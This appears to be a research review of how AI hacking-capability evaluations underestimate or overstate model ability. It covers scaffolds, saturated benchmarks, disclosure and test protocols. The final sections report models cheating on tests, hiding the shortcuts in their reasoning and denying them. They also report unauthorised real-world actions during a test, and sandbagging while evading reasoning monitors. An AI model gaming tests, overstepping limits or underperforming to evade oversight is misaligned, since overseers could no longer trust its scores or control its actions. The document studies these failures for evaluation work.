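| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

At Level 1, the spread between scaffolds shrank as predicted from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. At Level 2, Opus had the largest spread of any model, from 55.8% in ReAct to 83.7% with the planner, actor and rater. Its spread was also larger than Haiku's in log-odds (1.40 compared with 1.15), so the result doesn't depend on measuring in percentage points. In a statistical model of all the runs, the benefit from scaffolds also differed clearly between AI models, though not in the predicted direction.

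The 28-point spread for Opus depends heavily on how we treat the defect. Anthropic's servers sometimes returned an error code that the test software couldn't process. For Opus at Level 2, this ended 43 of 258 runs with the planner, actor and rater, but none with ReAct. If we count those runs as failures, the spread falls to 14 points, below Haiku's 20 and Gemini's 17. The 28-point figure leaves them out, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. But the error tended to occur after the software had trimmed the history, so the lost runs were probably longer and harder than average. The true spread is therefore likely between 14 and 28 points. It doesn't shrink steadily with model strength under either treatment.

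The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had no text editor and had to operate a web browser page by page, while the other two had an editor and a search tool. Comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effect of planning with the effect of better tools. The last column of the table compares the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools. The gap between them falls from 26 points for Haiku to 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, so within the Claude family, how the scaffold organised planning mattered much less for strong models. Gemini still had an 11-point gap. These results suggest that much of Opus's 28-point gain may have come from the better tools.

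The study also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, although the preregistration specified that it would be on. A model that can't reason at length before acting probably benefits more from a scaffold that makes it plan. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on their 45 hardest tasks, it scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent and slightly higher in Claude Code and OpenCode. This is weak evidence, since 11 points is only five tasks, but it suggests that results from studies without reasoning may overstate how much elaborate scaffolds help models as people normally use them. The same concern applies to the ProgramBench gains.

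The author gives two possible reasons for the large Level 2 spread in Opus. A poor scaffold may waste more of a stronger model's ability on hard tasks, or the easier questions may have left too little room for scaffolds to differ. Opus already scored 83% with ReAct at Level 1. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but both imply that a tie between scaffolds on easy questions is weak evidence of a tie on harder ones.

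### Larger spreads on the command line

Terminal-Bench is probably the closest of these benchmarks to hacking. Agents install software, run commands, interpret the output and decide when they have finished. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with scores in at least three scaffolds. The median spread in a model's scores across scaffolds was 13.6 points, and 14 of the 20 models had a spread of at least 10 points.

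| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread in points | Spread in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 49.6% | 15.7 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 78.4% | 13.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 18.4 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 | 1.02 |

The spread between scaffolds, in log-odds, is no smaller for the later models than for GPT-5. However, anyone can submit a scaffold to the leaderboard and tune it for the benchmark, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of entries. The spread therefore does not measure what planning or extra agents add. Claude Code, an elaborate product, had the lowest score with Opus 4.6, while the highest came from Meta-Harness, which improves scaffolds by automatic search.

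*When Agents Fail* (2026), a more controlled test, also found sizeable differences. It ran four models in the same four scaffolds on all 89 tasks, with four attempts at each. The best scaffold varied by model. DeepSeek averaged between 37.6% and 45.8%, depending on the scaffold, and MiniMax M3 scored 18 points higher in OpenCode than in DeepAgents. So the choice among ordinary scaffolds can still matter a good deal for command-line work, and a model's score in one scaffold may be below its score in the best one.

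### How far this carries over to hacking

The studies disagree less when separated by task. Scaffold gains have become small on repair tasks, which are short and routine, but remain larger on tasks where the agent has more to explore or organise. A lack of headroom explains some of this, such as why Claude Opus 5.5's scores on SWE-bench Verified are close across scaffolds. But it can't explain why OpenCode made no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro when two thirds of the repair tasks were still unsolved. Liu and Han also found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged about 74% on a data-analysis benchmark in all three scaffolds, which left plenty of room for improvement.

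Standard capture-the-flag puzzles resemble repair tasks: the target is clear, an automatic check decides success, and developers have reason to train on them. The coding results therefore make it plausible that a well-equipped plain agent comes within a few points of the commercial products on these puzzles, as Chen and colleagues found on tasks about keeping access to a machine. A large network attack is more like ProgramBench, since the agent has to explore an unfamiliar system and keep track of what it learns. A tie between plain agents and commercial products on short puzzles gives little reason to expect a tie on an attack of that kind.

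METR's result is some evidence against that concern, because its tasks are longer and, according to AISI's description of METR's benchmarks, include some cyber tasks. But METR reports a single horizon for the whole set, so a gain on the cyber tasks alone could have been missed. Hacking also needs tools that coding products don't, such as decompilers and persistent network sessions. Developers have put far more effort into coding scaffolds than into publicly available hacking scaffolds, so the best hacking scaffold in a published comparison may be further from the best possible one than the best coding scaffold is.

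The coding studies also show how many tasks a reliable comparison needs. On Liu and Han's hard set, two runs give different results on about six of 45 tasks. Even if one scaffold won all six, the result would be only barely significant, with p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03. Detecting a five-point difference 80% of the time took about 445 tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks, so at the same rate of disagreement, two single runs would differ on about five, and even five wins out of five would give p ≈ 0.06. A comparison of that size can miss a scaffold gain large enough to matter, so hacking studies need several runs per task or much larger benchmarks before a tie is strong evidence that two scaffolds perform equally well.

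## What published cyber assessments say about their own methods

Readers need to know the scaffold, the number of attempts and the limit on each attempt to judge how close a published hacking score is to the ceiling. The scores used in decisions about safeguards mostly come from AISI's reports and from the system cards that developers publish with new models. These documents often give the number of attempts and some kind of limit, but much less information about scaffolds.

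### Scaffolds, attempts and limits

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI believes the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The table lists some of the tests behind that judgement alongside Anthropic's runs on ExploitBench and AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. A dash marks a name or number missing from the written account of the test.

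| Test | Scaffold | Attempts | Limit on each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ExploitBench (41 browser flaws) | – | 5, pooled | – |
| OpenAI: ExploitGym (869 known flaws) | – | – | Token cap, no time limit |
| OpenAI: SRE-Bench (262 programs to reverse-engineer) | – | 1 and 4 | – |
| OpenAI: a real browser and operating system | Codex, up to 64 subagents | – | – |
| Anthropic: ExploitBench | One scaffold for all models | 3 in each of two variants | 300 turns |
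| AISI: harder puzzles | – | 5 | 50 million tokens |
| AISI: The Last Ones | – | 10 | 100 million tokens |

OpenAI names its scaffold only for the attacks on real software. Its experts gave GPT-6 Astra the standard Codex agent, web access and up to 64 subagents, then supervised for safety without contributing ideas. The model had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The browser build it attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, and adapting the attack took another 12 hours. This setup is probably closer to what a well-funded attacker would use than any benchmark run. But OpenAI doesn't report a run without subagents, so we can't tell how much the elaborate scaffold contributed.

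Anthropic's ExploitBench runs come closer to a scaffold comparison. Every model ran in the same scaffold, in a baseline version and a "nudged" version. The nudged version prompts the model to wrap up when it nears the 300-turn limit and to continue if it stops early. METR had suggested a similar prompt after seeing agents give up with budget left. But both versions have the same turn limit, so even identical scores would be weak evidence of a ceiling.

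According to *Section 3*, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with thinking mode off and effort at the default setting, although the model had a tool for writing out its thoughts between turns. These settings did not lower its Cybench score, which was 100%. Anthropic used the same settings for the harder cyber tests in that card, where more reasoning might have raised the scores.

Scores on the same benchmark can also differ because of how a tester counts attempts. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts achieves the final goal. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would earn full credit on 83% of flaws with five attempts, but on only 66% with three. OpenAI also changed its scoring and infrastructure after the previous card, which slightly raised the results. On another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably trace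 a crash to the right flaw. It said this limited how high scores could go, and it added a second agent to check the cause.

AISI is the most explicit about how far its scores could rise. It says that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and that it expects further gains beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues later found that the model's performance on one of those ranges, The Last Ones, had levelled off by 100 million tokens, though they may have used the later, stronger version. AISI also warns that the model's failure on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office-network part.

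The Mythos Preview report doesn't name the scaffold, so readers have to learn from AISI's other publications that AISI generally uses a ReAct loop with compaction. AISI's later paper on Zero Energy, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers tests with the developer's cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right condition for estimating what a model can do, but the results don't show what a member of the public could get from the same model.

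Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given way. Google also uses a lower alert threshold as an early warning. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. The lower threshold leaves some margin for tests that underestimate a model's abilities. Whether that margin is wide enough depends on the elicitation gap, and some of the gaps described earlier were very large.

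Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the tests behind one assessment that used thresholds of this kind. They include an easy tier (InterCode-CTF), a middle tier (an in-house suite) and a hard tier (challenges from the training platform Hack The Box). Eight other challenges measure key skills such as reconnaissance and building tools.

### Benchmarks near 100%

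OpenAI and Anthropic have declared standard hacking benchmarks saturated. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag suite and CVE-Bench, a set of publicly catalogued flaws, which it had used to judge whether a model reached "High", the level below Critical. According to AI World, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cybench was saturated and no longer useful for tracking progress. AI World reports that the model scored about 100% at pass@30, so some tasks may have taken many attempts.

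InterCode-CTF is also near its ceiling, since an agent built on GPT-4o had nearly solved it by 2024. It may still be useful for checking that a scaffold works, because if a strong model fails these puzzles, one of its tools is probably broken.

A score of 100% closes the elicitation gap on that one benchmark, since no scaffold could score higher, but it doesn't show how much harder the tasks could become before the model failed. If a model solves 35 of 35 tasks, we can be 95% confident that it would solve at least 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 92% of similar ones, but the result sets no upper limit on our estimate of its ability. In the Rasch model from the earlier discussion of headroom, a higher estimate of ability always fits a perfect score slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite.

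Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both easy and hard tasks. The results come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's card:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
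| Real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 15% | 38% |

On network attacks the two models look almost equal, because Sol had only six points left to gain. On the long scenarios, where both had plenty of room to improve, Astra succeeded more than twice as often. Saturation doesn't explain every small difference, though, since the models also tied at evading detection, where both failed about half the time.

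Epoch AI, a research group, found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also close to saturated, which hid how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Some early comparisons had used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the benchmark can't show whether a better scaffold would help the model.

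Replacement tests may not last long. SRE-Bench was new in the GPT-6 Astra card, and the model already solved 99.2% of it with four attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". If one model fails every run of a test and the next succeeds in every run, the test can't measure a scaffold gain for either. A scaffold comparison would need a model with results in between, or a count of partial progress.

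Scores on some tests are still well below the ceiling. In September, GPT-6 Astra failed 140 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, including all seven in the hardest category. It also failed 12 of the 22 targets in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, which uses software like that in the company's own systems. Tests like these would be better for comparing scaffolds.

### What AISI asks of an elicitation experiment

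A tester who claims that a score is near the ceiling has to show serious attempts to raise it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, summarises the checklist its teams use for this. AISI counts prompts, tools, repeated answers, scaffolds and groups of cooperating agents as elicitation methods, and cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

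The checklist begins with experimental design. Researchers should establish a suitable baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They should also guard against data leakage, for example by not tuning a scaffold on tasks later used to test it. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good scaffolds on 40 tasks, and each has a 50% chance of solving each task. The best of the ten will score about 62% on average, by luck alone. On a fresh set of tasks, it would score about 50% on average.

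Under the checklist, researchers should then look for "egregious failures" and fix them. In the Cybench comparison, for example, a tester following this protocol would have fixed GPT-4o's missing newlines before drawing conclusions about the model or the scaffold. Researchers should also ensure that the model uses external tools appropriately and try every prompting technique that could help. They should report failed ideas as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

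AISI's summary gives no numerical rule for when to stop, so "exhausting" prompt techniques is a matter of judgement. AISI treats the norms for the more creative parts of the work as still evolving. Google DeepMind acknowledged the same difficulty. How far testers should go also depends on the kind of attacker the test represents, since attackers differ in skill, knowledge and computing power.

Following the protocol makes a large, avoidable elicitation gap less likely, but outsiders can't easily check whether a tester followed it. The Mythos Preview report, published nine months later, gives token budgets and numbers of runs but doesn't describe a search for better scaffolds or prompts.

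### What research papers leave out

Another problem with academic papers is that they often test models well behind the frontier. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to find and code 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, 4,766 of them in full text. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other applied fields. The audit doesn't treat hacking as a separate field, so it is evidence about reporting habits in general.

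Its main measure uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper,

gap = ECI of the best model available when the researchers ran the test − ECI of the best model they tested.

The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. We can't use it to estimate the elicitation gap, because it measures how old or weak the tested models were rather than how much a better scaffold would have added.

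The size of the gap depends a good deal on the assumed test dates. Most papers don't report test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. This gap may be smaller partly because researchers who report dates are more likely to test recent models. But if the other papers' tests took place earlier than assumed, the frontier was lower at the time and the 10.45 figure is too high.

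The audit's findings on disclosure are more relevant to scaffolds. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a date for their tests. Of those that tested a model with optional reasoning, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. This setting can affect scaffold comparisons, and may have done so in the preregistered GAIA study. More than half of the abstracts also drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

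Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how several weaknesses in a test could combine. In their example, an old model, a poor scaffold, missing tools and other shortcomings together leave about 12% of what a frontier system could do. The scaffold step multiplies the result by 0.53, but it also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the factor can't be read as the effect of a poor scaffold alone. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this, and also that treating the factors as independent is a simplification.

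A proposed 13-item reporting checklist covers the exact model version, test date, reasoning settings, tools and scaffolding. An audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), scores papers and their code repositories on whether they disclose details such as the system prompt and the exact software image. Without the exact image, someone repeating a hacking test may give the agent a different set of preinstalled tools.

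### Scores that are too high

A score is a lower bound on the ceiling only if the model solved the tasks as intended. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be inflated, because its training data probably described some of the flaws. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. ExploitGym guards against this by having a second model confirm that the agent used the intended flaw.

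To test the model without such memories, OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. Memory therefore can't explain all of the model's skill, although it may explain part of the perfect score.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model examined sometimes attempted a prohibited shortcut in the cyber tests without being prompted to. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

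These figures count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised them. For GPT-5.4, the monitor flagged 67 of 475 runs. If all 67 shortcuts had worked, been missed by the reviewers and turned a failure into a success, the score would have been 14 points too high. That is an extreme case, though the monitor probably missed some attempts. For comparison, a larger token budget raised a score by 25 points in AISI's example.

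Scores could be inflated much more when testers check less carefully. When Lee and colleagues gave a hacking agent web search, copied solutions could have accounted for its entire gain. Cheating also "significantly affected" METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AISI. Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because the models did not consistently admit to their shortcuts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the shortcut.

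Automatic checks catch some of this. In its ExploitBench runs, Anthropic used a grader that repeats its checks under changed conditions, so that a hard-coded answer fails, and separately scanned the transcripts. It then sent the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

Cheating can also make a score too low. An agent that uses much of its budget on a failed shortcut has less left for the task. If the tester then counts the run as a failure, the score doesn't show whether the model could have succeeded within the rules.

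Stricter test conditions prevent some cheating, but they can remove tools an attacker would have. AISI used to give agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. During one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

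Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra without the public internet, and OpenAI used a version of ExploitGym that keeps agents offline and stops them from installing software. These limits make a success more trustworthy, but they also prevent an agent from looking up documentation or adding a missing tool. Tang and colleagues thought the freedom to install software partly explained why some scaffolds did better than others. A score from an offline test may understate what the model could do for an attacker with a normal internet connection, and it isn't directly comparable with AISI's earlier results.

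A model could also hold back on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, the model evaded the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found this behavior only when it instructed the model to underperform, and its other alignment tests suggest that the model breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But if a model did this unprompted, a better scaffold or a larger budget might not raise its score, and a tester could mistake the unchanged score for a ceiling.
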